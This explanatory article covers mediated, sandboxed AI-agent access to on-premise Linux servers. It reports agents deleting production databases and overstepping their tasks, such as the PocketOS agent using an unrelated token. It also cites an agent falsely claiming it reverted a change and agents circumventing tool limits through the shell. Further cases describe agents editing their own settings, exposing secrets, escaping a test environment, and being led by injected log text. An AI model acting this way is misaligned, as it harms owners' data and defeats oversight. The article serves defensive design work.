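# Giving AI agents sandboxed and audited access to on-premise Linux servers

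## What does it mean to give an AI agent access to a server through a mediator?

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by repeatedly calling tools, such as running commands, and reading the results. Organisations that run their own Linux servers have begun to let agents find and repair faults on them. In a common arrangement, the agent does not connect directly to a server. Every action goes through a mediator, which is software that checks the action, carries it out or refuses it, and records what happened. As a second protection, many designs have the agent try its repair on a copy of the server and require a person to approve the change before it is applied to the original. Most products of this kind are new, and much of the public information about them comes from their vendors.

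### Servers and the people who run them

A server administrator keeps an organisation's shared computers working. College Board's careers page *Network and Computer Systems Administrators* lists duties that include installing and upgrading software, reading system and application logs, checking that backups ran, and controlling which users have access.

Much of this work happens in a shell, a program that reads a typed command, runs it and prints the result. Administrators seldom sit at the machine, so they use SSH (Secure Shell), a protocol that opens an encrypted connection to a shell on another computer. The administrator usually keeps a private key file and the server stores the matching public key, so the server can verify the administrator without a password.

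Every process on Linux runs under a user account, whose rights determine which files the process can read or change. The root account is exempt from almost all of these restrictions, so a process running as root can delete any file, stop any service and erase the logs. The program sudo lets an ordinary account run particular commands as root, following rules that the administrator wrote. Installing a package, restarting a service or editing most system configuration normally requires root's rights, so an agent that repairs servers needs some of those rights. A command with a wrong path takes effect at once in a root shell, and Linux has no general way to undo it.

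### How model output becomes a command

A language model only produces text. *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (Granados, 2026) explains that without tools, the model suggests steps for the user to carry out and infers whatever it cannot observe. In an agent, a program around the model carries out the steps instead. The program gives the model a list of tools with a description of each. When the model's output requests a tool, the program runs it and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. This repeats until the model produces a final answer.

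The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open-source standard for connecting AI applications to external systems. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, introduced it in 2024, and the current version is dated 28 July 2026. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) divides the work among a host, clients and servers. The host is the application that contains the agent. It enforces security policy, handles the user's consent, and creates one client for each connection to an MCP server, which offers tools. An MCP server is a program, and it may run on a different machine from the Linux server it gives access to.

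A tool call is a short structured message. In the format that appears in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a request to read a log through an invented tool would look like this, leaving out some required metadata:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 2,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "read_log",
    "arguments": { "host": "web-3", "path": "/var/log/nginx/error.log" }
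  }
}
```

The MCP server replies with the log's text, and the client passes it to the model. If the call fails, the reply contains an error flag and an explanation, which lets the model correct the request and try again. A mediator can return a refusal in the same form, so the agent may respond by looking for another way to get the same result.

Because the model only proposes an action and other software carries it out, a check can always be placed between the two steps. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) does not guarantee that anyone has added a good one. Its specification requires that servers "must" validate inputs and implement proper access controls, but the implementer decides what counts as proper. It only recommends, with a "should", that a person be able to deny a tool call. An MCP server whose single tool runs any command as root would still use the standard message format. A vendor's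 statement that a product supports MCP therefore tells a buyer how the product exchanges messages but little about how safe it is.

### Machines inside machines, and configuration in files

A container is a group of processes that the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, isolates from the rest of the machine by giving them their own view of files and network. A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own kernel, and a hypervisor is the software that runs virtual machines on a physical host and keeps them separate. Containers on one host share its kernel, so a kernel flaw can break the separation between them, whereas a program trying to escape a virtual machine also has to get past the hypervisor. A snapshot is a saved state of a virtual machine's disk, and sometimes its memory, that an administrator can restore.

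Infrastructure as code means describing servers in files that a program uses to build or update them. Ansible is a widely used tool for this, and its files are called playbooks. Red Hat's *Get started automating with playbooks* defines a playbook as an ordered list of plays, each of which applies an ordered set of tasks to particular hosts. A task might install a package or replace a configuration file.

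On the website Infrastructure as Code, an engineer describes building a system on Amazon's cloud with a coding agent. When the agent issued commands directly, it took several tries to find one that worked, and the engineer writes that it "casually blows away data and application configuration". When the configuration is kept in files, the agent starts from something that works, and the engineer can test a change on a disposable replica before touching production, the live system. This is one practitioner's account without measurements, and it comes from a rented cloud, where replicas are easy to make.

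### What on-premise changes

On-premise servers run on hardware that their owner manages, usually in the owner's own building. A cloud provider checks each request to create, copy or delete a machine against rules that the customer wrote, and can record those requests outside the rented machines. An on-premise owner has no such provider and runs the hypervisor, network, backups and logs itself. If the mediator allows a request to delete a virtual machine, the next check is whatever the owner's staff set up on the hypervisor, which may be one shared administrator password.

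The same staff can change every layer, which is an advantage. They can put copies of servers on a network with no route to production, or send logs to a machine where the mediator has no account. But they have to set this up and maintain it themselves.

Administrators have also configured many on-premise servers by hand, through years of fixes and upgrades, and documented little of it. There may be no playbook for rebuilding such a server, and nobody left who remembers why a firewall rule exists. An agent has only the server's current state to go on.

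If an outside company hosts the model, every log line and configuration file that the agent reads leaves the premises as part of a request, even though the servers themselves are on-premise.

### One request in five steps

Suppose a web server, web-3, stopped serving pages overnight, and an administrator asks an agent to find out why and fix it. A given product may cover only part of what follows.

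The mediator first has to establish which agent is calling and on whose behalf, because every later rule depends on this. A careful owner gives the agent its own account on web-3 and its own SSH key, which the mediator holds and never passes to the model. An agent that uses the administrator's account has all of the administrator's rights, and the server's logs don't distinguish its actions from the administrator's. An MCP server may vary its list of tools according to the authorisation on a request, so an agent with diagnostic rights need never receive the description of a tool that restarts services.

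The mediator next limits which commands the agent can run. When the agent asks for the error log of nginx, the program that serves the pages, the mediator checks the tool, host and path against an allowlist of permitted commands, tools, paths or hosts and refuses anything not on it. The log shows that the disk is full, and another call shows that old log files take up most of it. With the default read-only setting, an agent using the mediator described in Red Hat's *Using the MCP server for RHEL to enable AI assistants* can find the cause but cannot delete the files.

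The repair requires permission to change things, so the work moves to a sandbox, an environment meant to keep whatever runs in it from affecting anything outside. Here the sandbox is a clone of web-3, which the hypervisor creates as a new virtual machine. Fluid, a tool that prepares clones for agents, works this way. The mediator returns an identifier for the clone. The current version of MCP has no sessions, so the agent must send that identifier with each later call, and the MCP server should check every time that this caller may use that clone. The agent can have root access inside the clone, where it deletes the old logs, corrects the rule that should have removed them, restarts nginx and checks that a page loads.

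*AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) distinguishes two uses of the word "sandbox". In systems security, a sandbox restricts what an untrusted program may do and reach, while AI researchers also use the word for simulators and supervised trials that produce evidence about behaviour elsewhere. A clone has to both restrict the agent and produce evidence, and these goals conflict. A clone with no network connection cannot damage the database that web-3 depends on, but for the same reason it cannot show whether the repaired web-3 still works with that database.

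Promotion means applying to production a change worked out in a clone. The agent writes the change down, say as a playbook with one task that corrects the rule and one that deletes logs older than thirty days. The owner does not swap in the clone itself because web-3 may have received data since the copy. A person reads the playbook and may know something that no test in the clone could reveal, for instance that the auditors require those logs for seven years. After approval, the mediator or a separate deployment system applies the playbook, and the agent still has no right to change production.

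The audit log records who or what did which action, when, where and with what result. For web-3, it should connect the administrator's request to the agent's calls, the refusals, the clone, the exact text of the playbook and the approver's name. Under the Model Context Protocol's security guidance, clients "should" log tool use for audit, so an owner who needs the record has to make sure that some component writes it.

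### Four sources of harm

A command that destroys data on web-3 can have four quite different causes, and a defence against one may do nothing about another.

The agent may make an honest mistake while doing its assigned task within its permissions, as the coding agent on Amazon's cloud did when it wiped application data. No attacker is involved, and the owner may have allowed every command the agent ran.

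In prompt injection, an attacker places text in data that the agent reads, and the agent follows it as an instruction. Servers hold a lot of text that outsiders wrote. For example, a web server typically records the browser name that each visitor's software sends, so anyone who can request a page can put a sentence in the access log. The agent that investigates the log has rights inside the network that the visitor lacks.

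An agent may also overstep its task to reach a goal. The administrator wanted web-3 restored, and the agent restores it by switching off the firewall or using a database password it found in a configuration file. No attacker is involved and the command works as the agent planned, but the administrator never authorised the method.

The remaining danger is a compromised mediator. The control node, the machine that runs the mediator and holds its credentials for the hosts, is a more valuable target than any single server. An attacker who steals those credentials or slips malicious code into a mediator update can attack the hosts without using the agent. The blast radius, the set of systems that an action can damage, then includes every host for which the control node holds a key.

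These categories overlap with the eight threats listed in *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026), which describes software that separates the actions a model proposes from the execution that the host application authorises. The threats include actions beyond the user's intended scope, prompt injection, irreversible side effects and malicious extensions. They also include tool poisoning, in which a tool's description contains hidden instructions, so a mediator can itself carry a prompt injection. Jin and colleagues present explicit permissions and records as a way to make agents easier to govern and inspect, but say they offer no formal guarantee of safety.

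### The reference monitor as a yardstick

The problem of using software to control an untrusted party's access to valuable resources is much older than language models. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reported to the US Air Force on computers that people with different security clearances had to share. The Air Force had workable ways of keeping outsiders out, but it lacked a defence against a malicious user who had legitimate access and could write programs. An agent with an account and a shell is in roughly the same position when it is under an attacker's influence.

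Anderson's answer was the reference monitor: a mechanism that checks every attempt by any program to use any other program, data or device against a list of what the user behind it may do. One can picture the list as a matrix, with users or programs in the rows, resources in the columns and permitted kinds of access in the cells. For web-3 it might read:

| | Logs on web-3 | Configuration of web-3 | Clone of web-3 |
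|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | read | none | read, write, execute |
| Deployment system | none | write | none |

Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism that enforces such a list. It must be tamper-proof, it must always be invoked, and it must be small enough for someone to confirm that its analysis and tests are complete, because otherwise nobody can know that it works in all cases.

The study's example of failure was GCOS III, the operating system of a Honeywell computer. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but to read or write a file, the program called on the operating system. Most of the operating system ran with that confinement switched off, so the check was not always invoked. Treating the operating system itself as the mechanism would not help, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many to verify. Several exercises had already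 shown that the system could be broken into, so it was not safe from tampering either.

A mediator can fail in the same ways. It is not always invoked if the agent can find a forgotten SSH key or reach the hypervisor's console. Less obviously, the agent can use a permitted tool to write a file that the server's scheduler runs as root at midnight, in which case the mediator checks the write but not the execution. The risk of tampering depends on where the mediator runs. MCP servers can be local processes or remote services, and if a mediator runs on the agent's own workstation under the same account, the agent can tamper with it through any other tool that edits files there. Running the mediator on a separate control node prevents this.

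Size is the hardest requirement to meet. An administrator can read and test a short allowlist and the code that applies it, but enforcement also depends on SSH, sudo and the Linux kernel, which alone has tens of millions of lines of source code. A gatekeeper model, a second language model that judges a proposed command before it runs, is even harder to verify because nobody can test it on every command. No mediator for Linux servers fully meets Anderson's standard, but the standard is still useful for comparing designs by how much software must be correct for a promise such as "the agent cannot write to production" to hold.

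Narrow tools are easier to defend than a shell. Anderson thought a secure query system was feasible even on the machines of 1972, provided that users could only run queries, not write general programs, and that trustworthy people had built the underlying system. A mediator that offers ten fixed diagnostic tools resembles that query system, while one that passes shell commands through allows the kind of general programming that defeated GCOS III. Anderson also observed that when a team of testers cannot break into a system, its security is still unknown, and the same is true when a vendor demonstrates an agent being stopped.

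The reference monitor's design assumes that hardware and communications are protected and that the system has reliably identified every user, which is why identity comes first among the five steps. It is designed to check only whether a user may perform a kind of action on a resource. An agent with the right to edit the nginx configuration can therefore break it, even if the reference monitor works perfectly. Narrow permissions can limit what injected text or an overreaching agent achieves, but a mistake within those permissions has to be caught in the clone or by the person who reviews the change.

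## What has happened when agents held direct access to production?

Agents with direct access to production have deleted live databases with no attacker involved. The PocketOS case of April 2026 is the best documented, because both the company's founder and its hosting provider published accounts. No report of the cases below mentions a mediator between the agent and the system it damaged. The cases are evidence of what a mediator would have to stop, but they provide little evidence of how well one works.

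### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle records. It kept its data on a volume (a virtual disk) at Railway, a cloud platform. AI Incident Database's *Railway API* dates the deletion to Friday, 24 April 2026. Jer Crane, the founder, gave the first account the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*.

Crane was using Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, which was running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was working in staging, the environment where a company tests changes before they go live. Crane calls the task routine and gives no more detail.

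The agent ran into a credential mismatch and set out to fix it by deleting a volume, which nobody had asked it to do. The deletion required an API token, a string that a program sends with each request to prove it is authorized. The agent searched for a token and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created it to add and remove web domains with Railway's command-line tool.

The agent then used the token to send Railway's API a single `volumeDelete` request for the volume that held the production database. The API did not require confirmation. By Crane's account, the deletion took nine seconds and also erased the backups, because Railway kept them on the same volume. The newest copy he could still restore was three months old.

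Crane alerted Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, within ten minutes, but more than thirty hours later Railway still could not tell Crane whether recovery was possible. On Saturday morning people arrived to collect rental cars, and the firms had no record of these customers. PocketOS restored the old copy, and Crane spent the day rebuilding bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

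The data came back over the weekend. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reproduces Crane's message, dated 27 April, saying that Railway had recovered it. ABC News's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) dates the message to Sunday the 26th. Crane and Cooper both said the data was restored within thirty minutes of their making contact.

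### What Crane and Railway disagree about

Abdelwahab gives Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, which confirms the request and the token on the user's machine. The account differs from Crane's on two points, and a third is still unclear.

Crane wrote that every Railway token is effectively root, with no limit by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab replied that Railway offers tokens for a whole account, one workspace, or one project and even a single environment within it. Crane's token had account-wide scope, the broadest, and Abdelwahab conceded that Railway's process did not make the choice obvious. Both may be partly right. A narrower token would have kept a staging task out of production, but Crane thought his token could only change domains, and Abdelwahab does not appear to list a token with that limit. Abdelwahab mentions fine-grained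 permissions only for OAuth, a sign-in method for third-party applications.

Crane quoted Railway's documentation as saying that "wiping a volume deletes all backups". Abdelwahab says that Railway also keeps "disaster backups" offsite for every customer, and that the older API route the agent used had made the backups look unavailable in the dashboard. He does not say where Railway stored the backups that customers set up themselves, so he leaves Crane's complaint about those unanswered.

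Accounts differ on how much data PocketOS recovered. Abdelwahab says the customer has "all their data". Techzine reports that PocketOS could not fully recover the past few months, which fits Crane's first post but not his later ones. Neither account includes the age of the offsite copy, so an outsider can't tell whether data from the last hours before the deletion survived.

The agent's own explanation drew much of the press attention. When Crane asked why it had deleted the volume, it listed the rules it had broken and said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging. This is weak evidence of what led to the deletion, because a model generates such an explanation after the event, as it does any other text. The rule it quoted forbade destructive commands in git, the version-control tool, unless the user asked for them. Read literally, the rule did not cover a request to a hosting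 provider. Crane concluded that written instructions only advise a model, and that enforcement has to happen in the API and the token system.

Railway has since changed the API to delay every deletion by 48 hours, as its dashboard already did, and it now delays the removal of backups too. Abdelwahab also recommends Railway's MCP server, which uses short-lived tokens and a fixed set of tools, "so it's not possible for an agent to go rogue". That claim goes too far, because the agent in April found a token and called the API directly, without going through the MCP server. A fixed set of tools doesn't stop an agent from using a token left in a file. Calling the API directly in this way violates Anderson's second requirement, that the check must always be invoked.

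### Other databases and live systems

An earlier case, from July 2025, involved Replit, a platform whose agent builds and runs applications for its users. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) briefly reports that the agent ran unauthorised commands and deleted a live database during a code freeze, a period in which nobody should change the system. The freeze, whatever form it took, left the agent able to delete data. Withdrawing the agent's write access to the database would have made those commands fail.

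Al Hasan and Biswas also describe a case from September 2025 in which a developer asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to patch a live service by adding code without modifying existing code. The agent changed a configuration file anyway, and the system failed to start. It then falsely reported that it had reverted the change. It also added a software library without checking that the service's platform supported it, which crashed production and forced an emergency rollback. The developer lost hours, partly because of the false report about the configuration change.

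In July 2026, an agent running on Claude Opus 5 mistook a production database for the test one and destroyed it, according to the Russian news report *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026). The backups restored only part of the data, and Antipov blames the unrestricted rights the developer had given the agent.

### The Swedish television edit

The most publicized case of October 2026 is also the least certain. The Swedish broadcaster TV4 postponed the start of a new season of the reality competition *The Challenge* from 22 November to 2027 because the finished edit had disappeared. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* cites unnamed sources who told the newspaper *Aftonbladet* that the production company, Mastiff, had given an AI agent access to the server and the agent deleted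 the season. TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent reportedly deletes full season of Swedish TV show* quotes the newspaper's estimate that several hundred days of work were lost.

TV4's explanation changed, according to The Insider's *ИИ-агент удалил смонтированный сезон шведского реалити-шоу The Challenge*. The broadcaster first spoke of a technical failure and said it knew nothing about an AI. Mastiff's chief executive declined to comment. TV4's programme director, Mia Lindqvist, then said that no AI agent had acted independently and that the main problem was that Mastiff's backup had not worked. Finally, TV4 announced that its investigation had found the cause to be "the human factor" at Mastiff, not AI.

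Lindqvist's wording is consistent with an employee having given an agent the wrong folder, and Digital Trends' *A TV show’s entire season was reportedly erased by an AI agent* interprets her statement as not ruling AI out. The later statement rules it out, but TV4 has kept the details of its investigation private. The conflicting accounts come from anonymous sources and from a company with a reputation to protect. Both agree that the edit could not be restored and that the raw footage survived, so editors can cut the season again.

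### Cases since then

In late October 2026, an AI security tool that a researcher was testing escaped its test environment and took customer data from the technology company WorkOS, according to Origo's *Kiszabadult a tesztkörnyezetéből egy mesterséges intelligencia, majd hackertámadást hajtott végre* (2026).

The next widely reported deletion, in November, involved a law professor's files. William Baude of the University of Chicago asked Claude to update page numbers in an old set of lecture notes and went to lunch. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* quotes the message he found on his return, in which the agent said it had deleted the current syllabus and a year of class notes. NDTV's *Professor Asked Claude For Help. It Deleted His Lecture Notes Instead* adds that he recovered everything from the version history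 of Dropbox, a file-storage service. The agent made the same kind of mistake as in the cases above, but its deletion did not remove the old versions Dropbox had kept.

Four ordinary controls would have prevented or limited most of this damage, and we can use the accounts to roughly compare which ones were in place.

| Case | Credentials limited to the task | Backup out of the agent's reach | Confirmation before deletion | Test work kept apart from production |
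|---|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | No, a token for domains could delete volumes | Only Railway's own offsite copies | No | No |
| Replit | No | Not stated | None that stopped it | No |
| Database of July 2026 | No | In part | Not stated | No |
| Television edit | Disputed | No, the backup failed | Not stated | Not stated |
| Professor's notes | No | Yes | None that stopped it | No, the agent worked among the originals |

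Owners lost hours or days when they had a backup the agent could not reach; otherwise, the loss was permanent or took months to repair. This pattern comes from five cases that journalists found worth reporting, and they seldom cover a company that restores a deleted database within the hour.

### How often this happens

Nobody has published a failure rate for agents with production access. Al Hasan and Biswas have made the most careful count. They collected 16,586 GitHub issues (reports that users file) from the repositories of 13 coding models and tools, including Claude Code. Three language models voted on each report, which narrowed the set to 789. The first author and two annotators read those and confirmed 547 as safety failures, meaning harm during ordinary use with no malicious request. The annotators agreed almost perfectly with the first author in two checks before they divided up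 the remaining reports.

The researchers rated 326 of the 547 failures as high or critical. Critical meant immediate and irreversible harm, and high meant severe damage repairable with a lot of manual work. Data was lost in 170 cases. One report can carry several labels. Destructive operations, defined as irreversible commands that delete data, code or system files without authorisation, occurred in 134 cases. In 100, the agent got around explicit access controls, deny-lists or permission boundaries, for instance by using a relative path to leave its permitted directory. In 86, the agent claimed without evidence to have done something.

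The 547 safety failures make up 3.3% of the 16,586 complaints. This is not the rate at which agents' sessions go wrong, because the study has no count of sessions. People are more likely to report a deleted database than a small annoyance, which pushes the severity figures up. Most users who suffer a failure probably never report it, and the three models may have discarded genuine failures before any human saw them, so the count of 547 is low. Over 65% of the failures occurred in bug fixing and in setup or configuration, which are jobs an administrator would give an agent. Without session counts, though, that share may only reflect how often users give agents those jobs.

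A second count, Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, lists 188 cases in which agents caused damage without any attacker. Cyera sells security software for AI agents and gains from a large number, and a list of cases doesn't show how often agents cause damage either.

Researchers at Texas A&M University tried to reproduce 108 reported incidents involving AI agents. HeadTopics' *本番DB削除、単位違いの送金……AIエージェントの“やらかし”108件の再現性をテスト*, a Japanese news summary of their preprint, describes the method. For each incident, a set of AI systems compared the report with first-hand information and built two offline environments, identical except that only one contained the supposed cause. A model from a different company checked the construction. A program then used the final state of the files and data, rather than the agent's own report, to decide whether harm had occurred.

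The team first ran five current models, and the highest recurrence rate among them was about 30%. Where none of the five repeated the damage, the researchers tried older or weaker models or adjusted the environment, and they eventually reproduced 96 of the 108. These reproductions show that the reported causes can produce the damage, but they don't measure how often this happens in practice, because every environment contained a trap by design.

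Sixty-two of the incidents had no attacker. In these, the agent overlooked ordinary features of its surroundings, such as a production database that the tests also used or a path that pointed to production. Among 72 tests that ended in actual harm, the most common causes were that the agent acted on the wrong target (23) or had the authority to take a serious action without a check or limit (21). Most of the harm still occurred when the user's instructions repeated a rule such as "do not change this", which is consistent with Crane's conclusion from a single case.

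### Which lessons carry over to on-premise servers

PocketOS rented its infrastructure, but the same kind of failure can happen on any Linux network. What a credential can do depends on the system that accepts it, not on what its creator intended. An SSH key made to copy log files every night will also open a full shell under the same account, unless the administrator restricted that key on the server. Old keys, database passwords in configuration files and hypervisor tokens in monitoring scripts carry the same risk as Crane's domain token. Before an agent gets an account, the owner can log in as that account, search for every credential it can read, and remove or narrow each one. The owner can also block the network path from the agent's machine to the hypervisor's management interface, so that the agent can't use a token there that the search missed.

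The lesson about backups applies equally to on-premise servers. LVM, a common Linux system for dividing disks into volumes, keeps a volume's snapshots in the same storage pool, and removing the volume removes them too. An agent with root can also delete a copy on another machine if the production server mounts that machine's disk with write permission. It is safer for the backup machine to connect to the server and fetch the data, and for the server to hold no credentials that work on the backup machine. Someone also has to restore a backup from time to time to check that it works, since Mastiff found out too late that its backup system was broken.

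Confirmation prompts on a Linux server give less protection than they appear to. The LVM command that removes a volume asks before deleting an active one, but an agent can skip the prompt by adding `-y`. Crane asked for a confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself, such as one sent to a person by text message or email. On an on-premise server, a system outside the agent's shell has to request that confirmation.

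On-premise staging and production environments often share more than their owners remember, including storage, a database server and sometimes an administrator password. The agent in the PocketOS case was working in staging throughout, but the staging label gave no protection.

An on-premise owner cannot count on the same kind of recovery. Railway's engineers knew where to find offsite copies that the company had made for its own purposes, but an on-premise owner has only the copies its own staff made and no provider to ask for others. Railway could also delay deletions by 48 hours for all its customers by changing its API. An on-premise owner has to build that delay, for example by letting the mediator rename a volume and having a separate job remove it later under an account the mediator cannot use. The owner does have the hardware, so someone who notices the deletion quickly can shut the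 machine down and try to recover the data from the disks before anything overwrites it.

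## How far do read-only tools and allowlists protect a server?

The agents that deleted production data all had some way to delete it, which an owner can avoid by giving an agent only tools that read. How well this works depends on which software enforces the limit. Read-only tools also don't protect the secrets an agent can read or keep false information out of the logs.

### Red Hat's read-only tools

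Red Hat's MCP server for Red Hat Enterprise Linux (RHEL) is a mediator that gives an agent diagnostic tools. The tools report on services, processes, logs, network and storage. In the first release, every tool ran commands that Red Hat had vetted, and none opened a shell. The model chooses a tool and fills in parameters such as the host, but it does not write the command.

Brian Smith, a product manager at Red Hat, demonstrated the tools on a test machine with an agent called goose and a model running on local hardware. The agent reported that the main filesystem was nearly full and traced much of the usage to a 25 GB file in a directory of virtual machines. It then read a file to find out why the web service was failing, and gave Smith step-by-step repair instructions. A vendor's demonstration on one machine can't show how often the agent's diagnoses are right.

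The tool that reads log files has an allowlist. RHEL Lightspeed's *Security Best Practices*, from the Red Hat project that develops the software in the open, explains that the owner lists the permitted paths in a setting. If the setting is missing, the tool cannot read any log file. For web-3 it might be:

```
LINUX_MCP_ALLOWED_LOG_PATHS="/var/log/nginx/error.log"
```

RHEL Lightspeed describes this list as a control on that one tool. A different tool reads the system journal, where Linux services record events, and Smith's agent used another, called Read File, to examine the web service. An owner should not assume that the list restricts those tools. They can reach at most what the mediator's account on the server can access.

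The mediator connects over SSH under whichever account the owner configures. Red Hat's installation steps create a separate account, `mcp`, without root rights and with its own key, but their sample SSH configuration turns off the check of the server's identity. RHEL Lightspeed leaves this check on by default and warns against disabling it on untrusted networks, so an owner should omit the line that turns it off.

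Red Hat describes the software as a developer preview that is incomplete, unsupported and not to be used in production. RHEL Lightspeed, however, calls the fixed tools safe for production systems "where you need answers without risk". The tools may well change nothing on the server, but reading from it still carries risks.

RHEL Lightspeed's package page, *MCP server for read-only Linux system administration, diagnostics, and troubleshooting*, shows release 1.4.1, though there may be later ones. The read-only tools are still the default, but an owner can now supplement or replace them with guarded command execution, an experimental mode in which the model writes scripts and a gatekeeper model checks them.

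Red Hat added this mode because the fixed tools were too narrow for some faults. In its example, users could not create files although the disk had 9.7 GB free. The filesystem had run out of inodes, the records it needs for each file, and the fixed disk tool does not report inodes. Any narrow set of tools will sometimes miss the cause of a fault. The owner can then add another fixed tool, here one that reports inodes, instead of giving the agent a general shell.

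### Four places to put the limit

Suppose the rule for web-3 is that the agent may read nginx's logs and change nothing. The owner can write the rule into the prompt, build it into the tools, apply it to the text of each command, or set it in the operating system. These differ in what they check:

| Where the rule is | What gets checked | Does it bind a script that the agent runs? |
|---|---|---|
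| Prompt | Nothing, the model may or may not comply | No |
| Tool definition | Calls to that tool | No, if another tool can run scripts |
| Filter on command text | The text that starts the script | Only before the script starts |
| Operating system | Each attempt to open a file, start a program or connect | Yes |

An instruction in the prompt, such as "do not change anything", is easy to write and may well reduce mistakes, but it did not prevent the deletion at PocketOS. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared such instructions with Anderson's three requirements for a reference monitor and found that they meet none. The instruction can be bypassed, because the model may not follow it. It is not tamper-proof, because text from a log reaches the model in the same input and can override it. Nobody can verify it, because its effect depends on a neural network.

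Red Hat's fixed tools enforce the rule in the tool definition, which is ordinary code that text in a log cannot rewrite. This limit is strong when those tools are the agent's only way to reach the server, but it fails when the agent also has a more general tool.

Li and colleagues showed this with three coding agents that run on a developer's own machine: Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. They ran each agent in a fresh container with no route to the internet and connected all three to the same model. In some tests, a script issued the tool calls to check what the software would block regardless of the model's behavior. In others, the model chose its own actions, and they ran each of these tests five times.

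Gemini CLI's file tool blocked writes outside the agent's working directory, even in the most permissive mode. In all five runs with the real model, the agent used its shell tool to write the file outside that directory, in four of them after the file tool had returned an error. The experiment involved no attacker, and the agent was only completing its task.

Network access followed the same pattern. The built-in web-fetching tools in Claude Code and Gemini CLI checked which host they contacted, but a shell command could reach an internal host under all three agents. When the model was free to choose, Codex CLI's agent reached the host in five of five runs and Gemini CLI's in one. Claude Code's agent never tried, though it was not blocked. Because all three used the same model, Li and colleagues suspect that the agents' prompts and toolsets caused the difference, but they did not test this.

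A central service can apply rules to all of an agent's tools at once. *AgentGuard* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes one that decides on each call from the agent's identity, the arguments and what the agent did earlier in the session. An owner could use it to forbid sending email once the agent has read a customer database. The part that enforces the decision sits between the agent and its tools, so it can block a call to a shell tool but can't control the programs that the shell starts once the call is allowed. The paper doesn't measure how well the system works.

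A mediator that offers a shell can compare each command with a list before passing it on. A list of forbidden commands is weak because Linux offers many ways to do the same thing. Al Hasan and Biswas's reports include agents that got around controls of this kind. An allowlist of complete commands with fixed arguments is much better, but a permitted program may be able to do more than its name suggests. Much of a command's effect also depends on things its text doesn't show, such as the program's configuration and the files it finds.

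A filter can also make a file look better protected than it is. In one of Li and colleagues' tests, Gemini CLI blocked an attempt to overwrite its own session record. The file itself had no protection, and the attempt failed only because a filter rejected one feature of the command's shell syntax.

On Linux, a program has to go through the kernel to open a file or start another program, and the kernel checks the permissions of the account the program runs under. A new process normally runs under the same account as the process that started it. If the account `mcp` has no permission to write to nginx's configuration, the same check will stop a file tool, a shell command or a script the agent wrote from changing it.

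### Setting the limit in the operating system

A new account starts with few rights, and the owner adds what the task requires. On web-3, the owner could let the account read one log directory. RHEL Lightspeed suggests adding the account to the groups `adm` and `systemd-journal`, which is quicker but gives it access to logs from the whole system.

When a sudo rule lets the agent start a program as root, every process that program starts normally runs as root too. The rule controls what the agent can start, but not what happens afterwards. A read-only account is therefore safest with no sudo rules, although the agent will then miss some information. RHEL Lightspeed notes that some hardware details require root, and that listing every network connection may require it too.

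SELinux, which RHEL enables by default, adds a second check in the kernel. It labels every process and file and refuses any access that its policy does not permit, so it can restrict even a process running as root. A new process keeps its parent's label unless the policy specifies a different one, so the same limits apply to everything the agent starts. However, RHEL's default label for ordinary login accounts leaves them almost unrestricted, so SELinux does little to limit the agent until the server's owner assigns its account to a confined SELinux user.

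Li and colleagues rate sandboxes on the host as meeting all of Anderson's requirements. However, they count a sandbox as verifiable if someone can check its policy in advance, which is a weaker standard than Anderson's requirement that the mechanism be small enough to analyse completely. The Linux kernel doesn't meet Anderson's requirement, but it is still far harder to get past than a prompt or a text filter, and administrators already depend on it to isolate human users from each other.

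Kernel limits apply to the processes that the agent starts, but not to programs already running under other accounts that act on the agent's requests. If the agent may query a database, the database process reads and writes the data with its own rights, so the owner also needs to set up a read-only database account for the agent. Similarly, the service manager restarts services as root for anyone whose request it accepts.

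Read-only access can also slow a server down. A search through years of logs may keep the disk busy while customers wait for it. Li and colleagues found that none of the three agents offered a setting to limit memory use. Linux can cap the memory and processor time of a whole account, so the server's owner can set the limit in Linux instead.

### The machine where the agent runs

These limits protect web-3, but the mediator also has to be safe from the agent. Red Hat's MCP server normally runs on the same machine as the AI application, which starts it and exchanges messages with it directly. The owner can set the allowlist of log paths and the name of the SSH account in that application's configuration file.

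Li and colleagues tested whether agents can change their own settings files. In the most permissive mode, each of the three agents wrote to its file in all five runs, and Gemini CLI's agent also did so in a more restricted mode. The researchers did not test whether the programs then adopted the changes. If a program does, an agent with a file-editing tool could widen its own allowlist.

They also found that a process can read the environment variables of another process running under the same user. These are settings that a program receives when it starts, and they often include passwords. When asked to read such a secret, Codex CLI's agent printed it in five of five runs and Claude Code's in four, while Gemini CLI's agent masked it every time. In Red Hat's container setup, the mediator can receive the passphrase for its SSH key through an environment variable, and the key itself is in the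 user's home directory. An agent with a shell under that user's account could probably obtain both and log in to web-3 without the mediator. It would then have the rights of the `mcp` account, which is another reason to keep those rights small.

A separate control node, or at least a separate account for the mediator, removes both risks. Red Hat's server can accept connections over HTTP, which would make a separate node easy to set up, but this mode has no authentication, and RHEL Lightspeed tells users not to run it in production. An owner who wants a separate node has to add authentication in front of the server or connect another way.

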